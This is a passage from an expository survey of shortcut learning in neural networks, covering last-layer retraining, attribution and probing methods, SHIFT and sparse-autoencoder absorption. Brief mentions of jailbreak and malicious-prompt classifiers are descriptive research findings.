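Training sets the weights u and v, which both start at zero. The factor of 3 makes the ground the stronger signal, as it might be when it fills most of the photograph. Training uses cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which is log(1 + e^(−m)), where m is the score if the photograph shows a cow and the negative of the score if it shows a camel. Each photograph changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. The slope has size 1/(1 + e^m), which is 0.5 at the start but only 0.007 once m reaches 5.

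If there are no conflicting examples, every photograph increases u three times as much as v, so u is always 3v. The ground then contributes 9v to the score and the animal contributes v. By the time m reaches 5, training has almost stopped and v is only 0.5. For a cow on sand, the score is −9v + v, or −4, and the model answers "camel". The model's weight on the animal is positive, but the ground outweighs the animal on every conflicting example.

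Suppose instead that 50 of 1,000 training photographs are conflicting examples. The ground is now the less predictive cue, but at the start its contribution to the score still grows about eight times as fast as the animal's. If we ignore the animal's small contribution, the ground's contribution levels off at about 2.9. At that point the ordinary photographs have slopes of 0.05 and the conflicting ones have slopes of 0.95, so their effects on u cancel. The total push on v has fallen from 500 to 95, and half of it comes from the 50 conflicting photographs.

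Geirhos and colleagues describe this effect when they write that cross-entropy encourages a network to stop learning once it has found a simple predictor. With enough training, the two-weight model would recover, because only the animal can fit all 1,000 photographs. A large network could instead memorise the 50 exceptions, which would remove most of the remaining pressure to learn the animal. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* also finds, in its theoretical analysis, that a bias towards available cues is inevitable in a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units but not in a linear one.

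Availability is hard to separate from predictiveness in practice. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) analysed training with a linear approximation called the neural tangent kernel and found that a cue's measured availability rose with its correlation to the label. The measure can also miss a cue that the network learns later than another shortcut, as happened in Waterbirds.

Training details also affect how much a network relies on a shortcut. Li and colleagues trained networks on coloured digits, where colour was the shortcut. The networks learned colour first, and shape became dominant only later. Adding random noise to the images increased the final shortcut bias, while training on smaller batches reduced it. Their theory also predicts that small batches help, but it assumes the network already contains separate parts for the core feature and the shortcut.

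### What a model represents and what it uses

A model that classifies birds by the background might have no information about the bird, or it might represent the bird but give it too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with networks trained on Waterbirds. When they replaced the test backgrounds with plain grey, the worst-group accuracy of a normally trained network rose from 73.8 to 93.7 per cent. For a network trained without any conflicting examples, it rose from 38.4 to 94 per cent. Both networks could recognise the birds but often relied on the background when there was one.

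The researchers then tried to correct such networks by changing only the last layer, which computes each class's score as a weighted sum of the features from earlier layers. They discarded this layer and trained a new one on a small set of examples with equal numbers from each group. They call this method deep feature reweighting.

| Dataset | Misleading cue | Worst group before | Worst group after | Average before | Average after |
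|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Background | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA (blond hair or not) | Gender | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | Negation words | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments (toxic or not) | Mentions of identity | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

A new last layer can only reweight the features it receives, so the information that improved the worst groups must already have been in those features. The averages fell because Kirichenko and colleagues weighted each group by its share of the training data, where the shortcut usually works.

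These networks had all learned from other data first, so they might have recognised birds before they saw Waterbirds. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images with a handwritten 0 or 1 above a harder picture. When the digit predicted the label perfectly, the networks scored 0 per cent in the worst group. A new classifier could still read the core feature accurately from their activations when the harder picture was another digit or an item of clothing. It did not do well when the picture was a photograph of a car or truck, which is much more complex than the digits. So a shortcut that is simple and reliable enough can leave the core feature poorly represented.

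### Limits of last-layer retraining

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied last-layer retraining to photographs of skin lesions. Nearly half of the benign cases, but none of the malignant ones, had a coloured patch stuck to the skin. Retraining raised accuracy on malignant lesions without a patch from 64 to 86 per cent, but lowered it on benign lesions without a patch from 94 to 78 per cent. Some of the neurons that the new layer relied on responded to the lesion when there was no patch and to the patch when there was one, and a last layer can't keep one of these responses and discard the other.

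Chew and Wang (2026), in *Deep Attention Reweighting*, measured how much this mixing matters. They changed either the core half or the shortcut half of an image and calculated the core half's share of the total effect on the output. That share was 69.9 per cent for the original network, 81.6 per cent after last-layer retraining, and 95.6 per cent for a network trained on data without the shortcut.

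They traced most of the mixing to a step that averages each feature over the whole image. Before this step, the core feature and the shortcut appear in different places. When they replaced the average with a trainable weighting of locations and trained it together with the last layer, the figure rose to 95.2 per cent. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, also found that networks can discard useful information before the last layer. They improved worst-group accuracy by training the new classifier on features from every layer.

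Earlier studies had reported that retraining helps even when the new examples have the same imbalance as the training data. If so, developers would not need to identify the shortcut. Hill and colleagues found no benefit when the imbalance really was the same. The gains came mainly from better balance between groups, and two methods that seem to work without better balance turned out to rebalance the groups indirectly. Retraining therefore depends on examples in which the shortcut fails more often than in the training data.

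### Where shortcuts form in the network

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, separated two effects of a shortcut on a network's layers. Some layers may encode the shortcut in a form that later layers can use, and some may lose the core feature. In one experiment, they added watermarks to photographs of ten kinds of object, and the watermark matched the object in 127 of every 128 training images. A ResNet-18 network trained on these images misclassified 25.3 per cent of clean test images, where the watermark carried no information. The same network trained on clean images misclassified 4.3 per cent, so the shortcut raised the error rate by 21 percentage points.

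They divided the network into six blocks and trained hybrids of the two versions in parallel, so that the blocks could adapt to each other. They then kept the early blocks of the watermark-trained network, trained the later blocks on clean images, and attributed any remaining extra errors to loss of the core feature in the early blocks. When they trained only the last layer on clean images, about 24 per cent of the 21 points of extra error remained.

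Tsoy and Konstantinov attribute the other 76 per cent to forgetting in the last layer. The features entering this layer still contained enough information to avoid those errors, so the main problem was that the layer did not use it. Across three datasets and four network designs, the last layer's share ranged from 67 to 88 per cent. This supports Kirichenko and colleagues' conclusion that most of the core information survives, but also shows that some of it is lost.

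To measure encoding, they did the reverse and trained the later blocks on watermarked images while keeping the early blocks from the clean network. A last layer trained this way made almost no extra errors, because the clean features gave it little access to the watermark. The third and fourth blocks accounted for about 72 per cent of the encoding.

No single block explained the whole effect in any experiment, and the location of the encoding varied with the dataset and the network design. The fifth block contributed at most 16 per cent of the encoding for watermarks, but around 60 per cent when the shortcut was a person's gender in a test of hair colour. Researchers therefore cannot expect to find every shortcut in one layer chosen in advance.

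## How shortcuts are found by looking inside a model

A developer can expose a shortcut with examples in which it conflicts with the intended feature, but such examples may not be available. If every positive X-ray in a collection comes from one hospital, the developer can't use those X-rays to test whether the model detects the disease or the hospital. Researchers can then look for the shortcut inside the model, using methods that support claims of different strength. Attribution shows which parts of an input affect the answer. A probe shows which properties the activations encode, and ablation gives the most direct evidence of which of those properties the model uses.

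### Attribution to parts of the input

An attribution method divides a model's output score among the parts of its input. This is simple when the score is a sum. In the two-weight classifier of cows and camels, trained without conflicting examples, the ground contributes 9v to the score for a cow on grass and the animal contributes v, so attribution assigns 90 per cent of the score to the ground. A deep network's score is not a simple sum, so attribution has to approximate one. Layer-wise relevance propagation, for example, starts with the output score and works backwards, dividing each unit's share among the units that feed into it, until every pixel has a value. Researchers display these values as a heat map over the image.

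In the best-known case, Lapuschkin and colleagues examined an image classifier that recognised horses well and found that it relied on a photographer's tag that appeared on many of the horse pictures (*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors*, 2019). The test pictures came from the same collection and had the same tags, so the classifier's accuracy did not reveal the problem.

A whole dataset produces too many heat maps for a person to inspect one by one. According to *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups* (Achara, Manickam and colleagues, 2026), Lapuschkin and colleagues addressed this with SpRAy, a method that shrinks the maps and groups similar ones. A person then looks for a suspicious pattern in each group, and still has to recognise it as a shortcut.

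Achara and colleagues automate part of that judgement for a cue that the auditor can name. They train two extra models on data in which the cue and the label are roughly independent. One predicts the label and serves as a reference, and the other predicts the cue. For each image, they divide all three models' heat maps into the same grid and rank the cells by attribution. They then measure how closely the audited model's ranks match the cue model's ranks, after allowing for what the reference model's ranks explain. This is a partial correlation:

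(r₁ − r₂r₃) / √((1 − r₂²)(1 − r₃²))

Here r₁ is the correlation between the audited model and the cue model, r₂ between the audited model and the reference model, and r₃ between the cue model and the reference model. If these are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.2, the result is 0.59. The reference model explains almost none of the correlation between the audited model and the cue model, which suggests a shortcut.

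Across five image datasets, Achara and colleagues found that one dataset can contain several shortcut patterns, which a single average map would hide. Blocking the regions that the audited model shared with the reference model substantially lowered its accuracy, so those regions contained evidence that the model needed. However, a highlighted cell may be one that neither model relied on, because a cell also counts towards the overlap if both models rank it lower than expected. The method also requires somebody to have already suspected a cue, and it needs data balanced for that cue.

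In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo and colleagues studied the harder case, where the person inspecting the model doesn't know what to look for. They trained models to rely on artefacts planted in the images, then tested whether explanations would reveal the artefacts. The explanations often failed, especially when the artefact was something like a blurred background instead of a visible object. Attribution methods also sometimes pointed to an artefact that the model did not use.

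The difference between a tag and a blur helps to explain both results. A heat map shows locations, and a tag, unlike a blur, has a location of its own. The map will highlight a cow whether the classifier recognises it by coat texture or by shape.

### Probes for the cue and the label

A probe can test for a cue that has no separate location, provided the researcher has labels for it. But an accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses the cue. In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) tries to address this problem by comparing two probes. One predicts the task label and the other predicts the cue, both from the same layer's activations averaged over all tokens. Singh measures entanglement as the absolute cosine similarity between the two probes' directions. If both directions have length one and the cosine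 is 0.28, moving an activation one unit along the cue's direction changes the label probe's score by 0.28. If the cosine is near zero, the same movement barely changes the score.

Singh fine-tuned two small models, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one set of runs, negative training sentences were in capitals and positive ones in lower case. In another, positive sentences began with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". Llama's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2 per cent when no training sentences followed the capitals rule to 49.0 per cent when 99 per cent did. In separate runs used to test a remedy, the final cosine between the capitals direction and the label direction was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For the speaker prefix it was below 0.01 in both models, although a probe could detect the prefix almost perfectly.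 Singh concludes that a cue does harm when its direction lines up with the label's, and that its presence alone is not enough.

The results support this only weakly. In the main runs, the speaker prefix left Llama with a 30-point gap between sentences with and without the cue. A third shortcut, based on how many words two sentences share, left a gap of 15 points. The cosine for both shortcuts lay between about 0.09 and 0.15 during training, so it did not predict which would leave the larger gap. For capitals, Gemma had a higher cosine than Llama but a smaller gap.

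Singh also added a term to the training loss that penalizes alignment. Accuracy without the cue rose by exactly 10.0 points for both models, on both capitals and shared words. Four identical gains would be a surprising coincidence, and the plots of repeated runs are labeled "illustrative". The method needs independent replication before anyone relies on it as a detector. It also compares two probes that Singh trained, neither of which is the classifier that produces the model's answers.

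### Predicting sensitivity to irrelevant details

Mishra, Sharma and Kumar (2026), in *Confidence Without Cause*, trained a probe to predict a change in the behaviour of the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They built 155 families of physics problems, each with four versions that differ in one irrelevant detail, and used a computer algebra system to check that the detail could not change the answer. In one family, the task is to find the kinetic energy of a 2 kg object moving at 6 m/s, and the problem also gives the area of the laboratory floor, which ranges from 10 to 80 m². The model correctly answered 36 J all four times, but the probability it assigned to this answer was 2.8 times as high with the smallest floor as with the largest.

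Mishra and colleagues called a family sensitive if changing the detail could reduce the probability of the correct answer by a factor of at least 1.65, which is a drop of 0.5 in its natural logarithm. Half of the 140 families they labelled for Qwen were sensitive. The largest effects occurred when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. In a problem whose answer was 6.928 N·m, an irrelevant torque of 6.9 N·m reduced the probability of the correct answer by a factor of more than 20,000.

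The probe reads layer 18 at the last token of the prompt, before Qwen has written anything, and averages the activations over a family's four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it on families that they had left out of its training, and compared it with other ways of predicting which families are sensitive:

| What the predictor uses | AUC |
|---|---|
| Hidden states, with a probe trained to predict correct answers | 0.766 |
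| Hidden states, with a probe trained to predict sensitivity | 0.760 |
| Qwen's uncertainty about the next token | 0.727 |
| Qwen's outputs on two versions of the problem | 0.668 |
| The words of the prompt | 0.651 |
| Qwen's written reasoning | 0.599 |
| The judgement of a language model with no training on the task | 0.480 |

The probe did much better than a classifier trained on Qwen's written reasoning, so the hidden states contained information that the classifier could not extract from the text. But the probe's advantage over next-token uncertainty was only 0.033, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.074 to 0.141. Calculating that uncertainty requires only the model's output probabilities, not its activations. A probe for correct answers predicted sensitivity just as well, which suggests that the sensitivity probe partly detects hard problems. When Mishra and colleagues removed the part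 of the sensitivity probe's score that correctness explained, its AUC was still 0.738.

It is unclear how far the probe generalises. About 71 per cent of the families had a close relative in the training set. When the researchers held out a whole area of physics, such as thermodynamics, the AUC was 0.750, but they could not distinguish this from the results of probes trained on shuffled labels. They also chose layer 18 because it scored best of the 28 layers and did not adjust the result for that choice.

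To test what Qwen uses, researchers disabled four attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between tokens, at layer 16 in 20 strongly sensitive families. This removed the drop in confidence, while random changes of the same size removed only 2 per cent of it. Accuracy on 40 other families barely changed, from 70.0 to 71.3 per cent. This is much stronger evidence of what Qwen uses than the probe provides. However, the intervention overshot, removing 187 per cent of the drop on average, so Qwen became more confident when the irrelevant number was close to the answer. The same procedure had no reliable effect in Llama or DeepSeek models.

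### SHIFT

Both probes need labels for the cue or for its effect, so the researcher must decide in advance what to look for. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, propose a method that starts with the model's latents and leaves the decision until later. They call it SHIFT, short for Sparse Human-Interpretable Feature Trimming. It has five steps:

1. Train a classifier on a language model's activations.
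2. Estimate how much each SAE latent contributes to the classifier's accuracy on the training data, and keep those with the largest effects.
3. Ask a person to inspect each of these latents and decide whether it is relevant to the task.
4. Set the irrelevant latents to zero whenever the model runs.
5. Optionally, retrain the classifier on the same data with those latents still at zero.

None of these steps requires a conflicting example. The person in step 3 can reject a latent for gender because gender should not determine a profession, even if gender predicts the profession perfectly in the data.

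Step 2 would be slow if it required a separate run for every latent. A faster method estimates each latent's effect by multiplying its activation by the slope of the loss, but the estimate can be badly wrong when the loss is nearly flat. Suppose a latent with an activation of 5 supplies the classifier's whole score, so the loss is log(1 + e⁻⁵), or 0.007. Removing the latent would raise the loss to log 2, an increase of 0.69. The slope at 5 has size 0.0067, so the faster method estimates an increase of only 0.03. Marks and colleagues instead use the average slope at ten points between zero and the actual activation, which gives an estimate of 0.81. This is too high, but it shows that the latent is important.

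They tested SHIFT on Bias in Bios, a dataset of short professional biographies. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted profession perfectly. The test set contained equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The researchers trained classifiers on the activations of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, and step 2 selected 67 latents in Pythia and 46 in Gemma. They judged each latent by the texts that activated it most strongly and the words it made the model more likely to produce, and rejected 55 of the latents in Pythia and 43 in Gemma.

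The table gives accuracy on the test set. "Gender" is how often the classifier called a man a professor or a woman a nurse. It should be 50 per cent.

| Method | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
| Random latents ablated | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
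| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 90.2 | 60.1 | 50.1 | 67.7 | 86.7 |
| Latents chosen with test labels | 88.5 | 80.8 | 54.3 | 53.7 | 62.9 | 56.7 |
| Neurons chosen with test labels | 75.5 | 65.1 | 73.2 | 84.3 | 41.5 | 5.6 |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

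Because the four groups are equal in size, accuracy on the conflicting examples (male nurses and female professors) equals the profession figure minus the gender figure, plus 50. SHIFT with retraining raised this accuracy from 24.5 to 91.1 per cent in Pythia and from 35.8 to 92.6 per cent in Gemma. Accuracy on the male professors and female nurses fell by only 4.2 points in Pythia and 2.2 in Gemma.

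Retraining on the same biased data did not bring the bias back, because the gender latents were still at zero. By contrast, the last-layer retraining that Kirichenko and colleagues used requires a new set of balanced examples. In Gemma, retraining was essential because the researchers had rejected all but three of the selected latents, and the classifier performed poorly until it had adjusted to the remaining activations.

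Ablating the same number of random latents had almost no effect, so the choice of latents mattered to SHIFT's success. Neurons were a poor substitute for latents because the researchers could interpret hardly any of them, and the neurons that contributed most to the gender bias also carried information about profession. The strongest competitor was the concept bottleneck, which lets a classifier see only how similar an activation is to each of a set of concept vectors. Like SHIFT, it needs no conflicting examples, and in Gemma it outperformed the version of SHIFT that skips retraining.

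Marks and colleagues built the gender shortcut into the experiment and then judged the latents themselves, so the experiment does not test whether a person would recognise an unexpected shortcut. The experiment also depends on step 2 finding the relevant latents, and absorption can interfere with that.

### Gendered words and the difficulty of the test

The Alignment Forum post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* argues that this dataset is too easy. Ten of the 55 latents that Marks and colleagues ablated in Pythia come from the embedding layer, which represents each token before the model combines it with context. Ablating only those ten gave 85.6 per cent accuracy and 72.3 per cent worst-group accuracy, close to the 88.5 and 76.0 per cent from ablating all 55. Ablating only the other 45 gave 84 and 58.5 per cent.

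An even simpler method in the post doesn't use an SAE. It deletes pronouns and gendered titles from the biographies and trains an ordinary classifier on the activations of Pythia's layer 1. The classifier scored 93.7 per cent overall and 89.2 per cent in the worst group, slightly better than SHIFT with retraining. It scored 86.5 per cent overall when trained on layer 4, which Marks and colleagues had used.

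Someone has to suspect gender before deleting gendered words, whereas SHIFT could in principle reveal an unsuspected cue. In this experiment, though, a list of the words that best predict the label would probably have revealed gender just as well. The experiment therefore shows that SHIFT can remove a cue made up largely of individual words, but gives little evidence about cues that a model has to infer from context. The post attributes this to the dataset and doesn't conclude that SHIFT is a bad method. It suggests harder tests, such as removing sycophancy from a reward model, which scores another model's answers during training. The cue would then be agreement with the user, which no short list of words identifies.

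### The Spurious Correlation Removal score

SAEBench includes an automated test based on SHIFT, called Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR). It trains a probe on data in which a cue predicts the label perfectly, then ranks the latents by how much their average activation differs between examples with and without the cue. It ablates the top N latents, usually ten, and calculates

SCR = (A₁ − A₀) / (A₂ − A₀)

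A₀ and A₁ are the biased probe's accuracies on balanced data before and after the ablation, and A₂ is the accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data. A score of 1 means the ablation closed the whole gap between A₀ and A₂. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining would score 0.86 in Pythia and 0.30 in Gemma.

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) tested whether SCR gives higher scores to better SAEs. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on artificial activations made from known features, so he could measure how closely each dictionary matched the true one. With ten latents ablated, SCR scores had a rank correlation of 0.65 with this measure, but a dictionary made of the true features scored lower than 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. With 500 latents ablated, the correlation was −0.64, so better dictionaries tended to get lower scores.

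The score also gave odd results on Gemma-2-2B. When 500 latents were ablated, it fell as the SAEs trained, as if training made them worse. When ten were ablated, it fell for two of the four SAEs in one comparison. The score was also noisy. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds, getting an average of 0.174, and estimated that two SAEs would need to differ by at least 0.031 for a single pair of scores to show a real difference.

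Ablating a fixed number of latents may explain part of the problem. If a dictionary represents the cue with one latent, ablating ten removes nine others, and some of those may carry information that the probe needs. Ablating 500 removes about an eighth of the latents in each artificial dictionary. A dictionary that spreads the cue over many latents could therefore score better. Chanin does not show that this is the cause, but he recommends that researchers stop using SCR to evaluate SAEs.

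Chanin's result doesn't overturn the SHIFT experiment. Marks and colleagues selected latents by their effect on the classifier and had people review them, while SCR selects them automatically by their activation. SCR also uses the removal of a bias to rank dictionaries, whereas the SHIFT experiment measured the removal itself, on examples where gender and profession conflicted. Chanin audited only the SAEBench version, and even its score reflects severe damage, dropping from 0.208 to about zero when he shuffled an SAE's decoder columns.

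The audit weakens the case for using SHIFT more widely. The Alignment Forum post cited SAEBench among follow-up studies with promising results on more complex data, but if SCR can't rank dictionaries reliably, a higher SCR score is poor evidence that a new SAE would make SHIFT work better.

### Latents that depend on one dataset

A developer with training data from several sources can identify suspicious latents before anyone reads their labels by leaving out one source at a time. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, did this for classifiers that detect malicious prompts, such as attempts to make a language model ignore its safety rules. He combined 18 public datasets, which contained about 105,000 prompts in total. Many of the datasets contained only malicious prompts or only harmless ones, so a classifier could often label a prompt correctly by recognising its source.

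A classifier trained on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B had an AUC of 0.996 when the test prompts came from the same datasets as the training prompts. The AUC fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out each dataset in turn and tested on it. A separate classifier identified a prompt's dataset from SAE latents with 96.6 per cent accuracy, so the latents contained the information needed for a shortcut.

To find latents that might carry the shortcut, he trained a classifier on the latents of an SAE and compared its weights with and without each dataset. Let w be a latent's weight in the full classifier and wᵢ its weight when dataset i is left out. The latent's retention is

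r = the smallest value of wᵢ / w over all datasets

Suppose a latent has a weight of 0.80 in the full classifier. If its weight stays between 0.72 and 0.85 whichever dataset is left out, its retention is 0.90. If leaving out one dataset reduces the weight to 0.02, its retention is 0.025, and the original weight came almost entirely from that dataset.

Fomin flagged latents with a retention of 0.5 or less. Among the 50 latents with the largest weights, he flagged 14 in Llama (28 per cent) and 22 in Gemma-3-27B (44 per cent). Six of the 14 in Llama fired at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on harmless ones, so a simple comparison of firing rates would have made them look useful. The share flagged depends heavily on the cut-off. In Llama, it ranges from 14 per cent at a cut-off of 0.3 to 56 per cent at 0.7.

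A latent can have low retention without being a shortcut. The Mosscap dataset consists of attempts to extract a password, so a latent for requests to reveal a password could lose most of its weight when Mosscap is left out, even though it detects a real attack. Latents that nearly always fire together can also exchange weight. If two such latents each have a weight of 0.5, and leaving out a dataset changes the weights to 0.2 and 0.8, the classifier's answers barely change, but the method would flag the first latent because its retention is 0.4.

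Fomin then tested whether the 14 flagged latents in Llama caused the poor performance on new datasets. Ablating them lowered the AUC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other latents supplied similar information, so he does not claim that they caused the poor performance. The result also doesn't show that the classifier avoids shortcuts, since the same dataset cues could be spread over many unflagged latents.

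He also tried to remove the dataset cues from the activations by projecting out the 16 directions that best identified a prompt's dataset. Average accuracy on held-out datasets fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. Accuracy changed much more on some individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on one dataset of email attacks and falling by 34.4 points on a dataset of attacks hidden in the output of software tools. Some of the directions that identify the dataset therefore also help to detect attacks.

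## How absorption can hide a shortcut from an auditor

Suppose an auditor suspects that a classifier relies on gender. The quickest check with an SAE is to find a latent labelled "female", see whether it fires, and ablate it to see how the output changes. If narrower latents have absorbed the gender direction, this check misses every text on which they fire instead of the "female" latent. SHIFT can fail in the same way, because a person chooses which latents to remove by what each one appears to track.

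### A constructed example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A classifier reads biographies and decides whether each person is a nurse or a professor. In the developer's collection, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man. The classifier answers "nurse" when this score is positive:

score = 4g + n − 0.5

Here g is the amount of the gender direction in the text's activation, which is 1 for a woman and 0 for a man, and n is 1 if the text describes nursing work and 0 if it doesn't. Female nurses score 4.5 and male professors score −0.5, so the classifier labels the whole collection correctly. A female professor would score 3.5 and be labeled a nurse, but the collection has none.

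The collection contains biographies of 1,000 nurses, and the "female" latent fires on 800 of them. The other 200 use a female title for an earlier job ("waitress", "actress", "stewardess" or "barmaid", with 50 biographies for each). Each title has its own latent, which has absorbed the gender direction, so the "female" latent does not fire on those 200. The SAE still reconstructs all 1,000 activations correctly.

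The auditor ranks the latents by how much ablating each one lowers the average score. The "female" latent ranks first with an effect of 3.2, and the four occupation latents have an effect of 0.2 each. If the auditor inspects only latents with an effect above 0.5, they will not see the occupation latents. Even if they did, they might keep them, since "waitress" looks like a reasonable thing for an occupation classifier to detect.

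Now suppose the developer uses the classifier on 1,000 female professors, a fifth of whom once had one of the same four jobs:

| What the auditor removes | Average score of the nurses | Nurses called nurses | Female professors called nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The "female" latent | 1.3 | 1,000 | 200 |
| The "female" latent and the four occupation latents | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |
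| The whole gender direction | 0.5 | 1,000 | 0 |

The classifier gives the right answer for every nurse in all four rows, so testing it again on the original collection would not reveal the 200 remaining errors.

A gender probe would reveal the four occupation latents. The auditor can't train it on this collection, where gender and profession always coincide, because the probe would learn to detect nursing too. Training it requires labelled texts in which gender and profession vary independently. Let w be the probe's unit-length direction. After ablating the "female" latent, the auditor measures w·x on each nurse's biography and gets 0 for 800 of them and 1 for the other 200. The auditor can then find the four latents by examining those 200 texts.

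The auditor could also remove the gender direction itself by replacing x with x − (w·x)w. Chanin and colleagues used a similar projection on the "short" latent. In a real model, other features overlap with this direction, so removing it would damage them slightly.

The example also assumes one activation per text. A real SAE computes activations for every token, so a latent that does not fire on "waitress" may still fire on "she" in the next sentence. Absorption is therefore most likely to mislead an auditor when the concept appears only once, or when the classifier reads a single token.

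### A shortcut declared absent and a shortcut declared removed

Suppose a professor who once worked as a waitress complains that the classifier labeled her a nurse. The auditor looks up her biography, finds that the "female" latent did not fire, and wrongly tells her that gender played no part. The same answer would be wrong for the 199 others like her.

The auditor could make the same mistake about the whole classifier. If 20 narrow latents each covered 50 nurses, the "female" latent would never fire on the collection. Each narrow latent would have an average effect of 0.2, below the auditor's cut-off, so the auditor would conclude that the classifier doesn't use the shortcut.

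An auditor who finds the "female" latent may instead conclude too early that the shortcut is gone, because ablating the latent lowers the average score by 3.2. The size of that drop doesn't show how much of the shortcut is left. The remaining shortcut affects only women with certain earlier jobs, so a small sample of female professors could easily miss it. Running the probe again after the ablation would catch this mistake. Running it earlier would also keep the auditor from wrongly trusting a silent latent.

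Absorption does no harm here if the auditor also ablates the absorbing latents, as the third row of the table shows. This may have helped SHIFT, since the latents that Marks and colleagues ablated included some for individual words. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), ablating nine selected latents together cut a model's accuracy on one task from 100 to 18.4 per cent, while ablating random sets with similar activity left it at 93.6 per cent on average. The experiment did not test for absorption, and according to the paper, some of the nine latents may be unnecessary.

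Ablating an absorbing latent also removes the child feature. Without the "waitress" latent, the classifier loses the person's occupation as well as her gender. Researchers who use SAEs to erase concepts from image generators have a related problem. According to *Disentangled Sparse Representations for Concept-Separated Diffusion Unlearning* (2026), correlated attributes often share latents, which makes it hard to remove one and keep the other. *SAEmnesia* (2025) found that the top latent for an object fired on only part of the object in the image, and attributes this to feature splitting. Both papers use labels during training to separate the concepts, so their remedies work only for concepts that someone has already named.

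### SAE probes against plain probes

None of the studies below tested whether absorption hid a shortcut, but they measured how well latents detect concepts in general. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained probes on SAE latents for 113 classification tasks and compared them with five kinds of probe trained directly on the activations of Gemma-2-9B. They then added SAE probes to the other five options and used validation data to pick the best method for each task. This selected an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks and slightly lowered the average test score. SAE probes didn't help on average when training data were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than logistic regression when some labels were wrong.

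They also did worse when the test inputs differed from the training inputs. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", the best latent had an AUC of 0.99 on English sentences but 0.64 on their French translations, because it never fired on the French phrase. Absorption could produce this gap if a latent for the French phrase had taken over a shared "living room" direction. But the SAE may also have split the concept by language, or the model may have no shared direction for it at that layer. To establish absorption, someone would have to find a French latent that supplies the English latent's direction.

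Two other results in the paper help show how much absorption explains. SAEs with more active latents made better probes. Absorption could explain this, since sparser SAEs absorb more, but so could the mixing of features that occurs when L0 is too low. A comparison of eight SAE designs found only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement in the newer ones, including Matryoshka SAEs, which had the least absorption in SAEBench. If absorption were the main reason that SAE probes underperform, Matryoshka SAEs should have done clearly better.

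The latents did reveal a shortcut in one dataset, where the task was to tell text by ChatGPT from text by people. One latent that fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation had an AUC of 0.82. Kantamneni and colleagues checked the data and found that the ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop. They could have found this without an SAE, because a plain logistic regression probe, run on 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, also responded most strongly to punctuation.

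### Google DeepMind's negative results

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar test on a task more relevant to safety. They trained probes to detect harmful intent in prompts to a chat version of Gemma 2, then tested them on other datasets and on jailbreaks (prompts worded to get a model to ignore its safety training) that they had left out of training. A plain linear probe had an AUC of about 0.999 on the new prompts. Probes that used a single latent could not fit the training data. Probes with about 20 latents fitted it and did well on prompts like those in the training data, but were clearly worse on the new ones.

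Absorption could explain part of this. A latent for harmful requests might not activate on particular kinds of harm that have their own latents, and a probe with 20 latents would leave out any absorbing latent that mattered only for the new jailbreaks. But Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstructions, and these had an AUC 0.048 lower on the new prompts than probes trained on the original activations. Absorption leaves the reconstruction intact, so it can't account for this loss, which occurred because the SAE had discarded some of the information.

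The researchers offer other possible explanations. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, or the dictionary may lack some necessary directions. Because of these results and similar ones elsewhere, the team decided to give SAE research a lower priority.

They also used an SAE to find a shortcut. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to detect question marks, and only the harmless dataset contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before the comparison. These corrections probably helped the plain probe too, so the comparison doesn't reflect the SAE's role in finding the problem, although they think simpler methods could plausibly have found it as well.

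### Comparisons with partly random dictionaries

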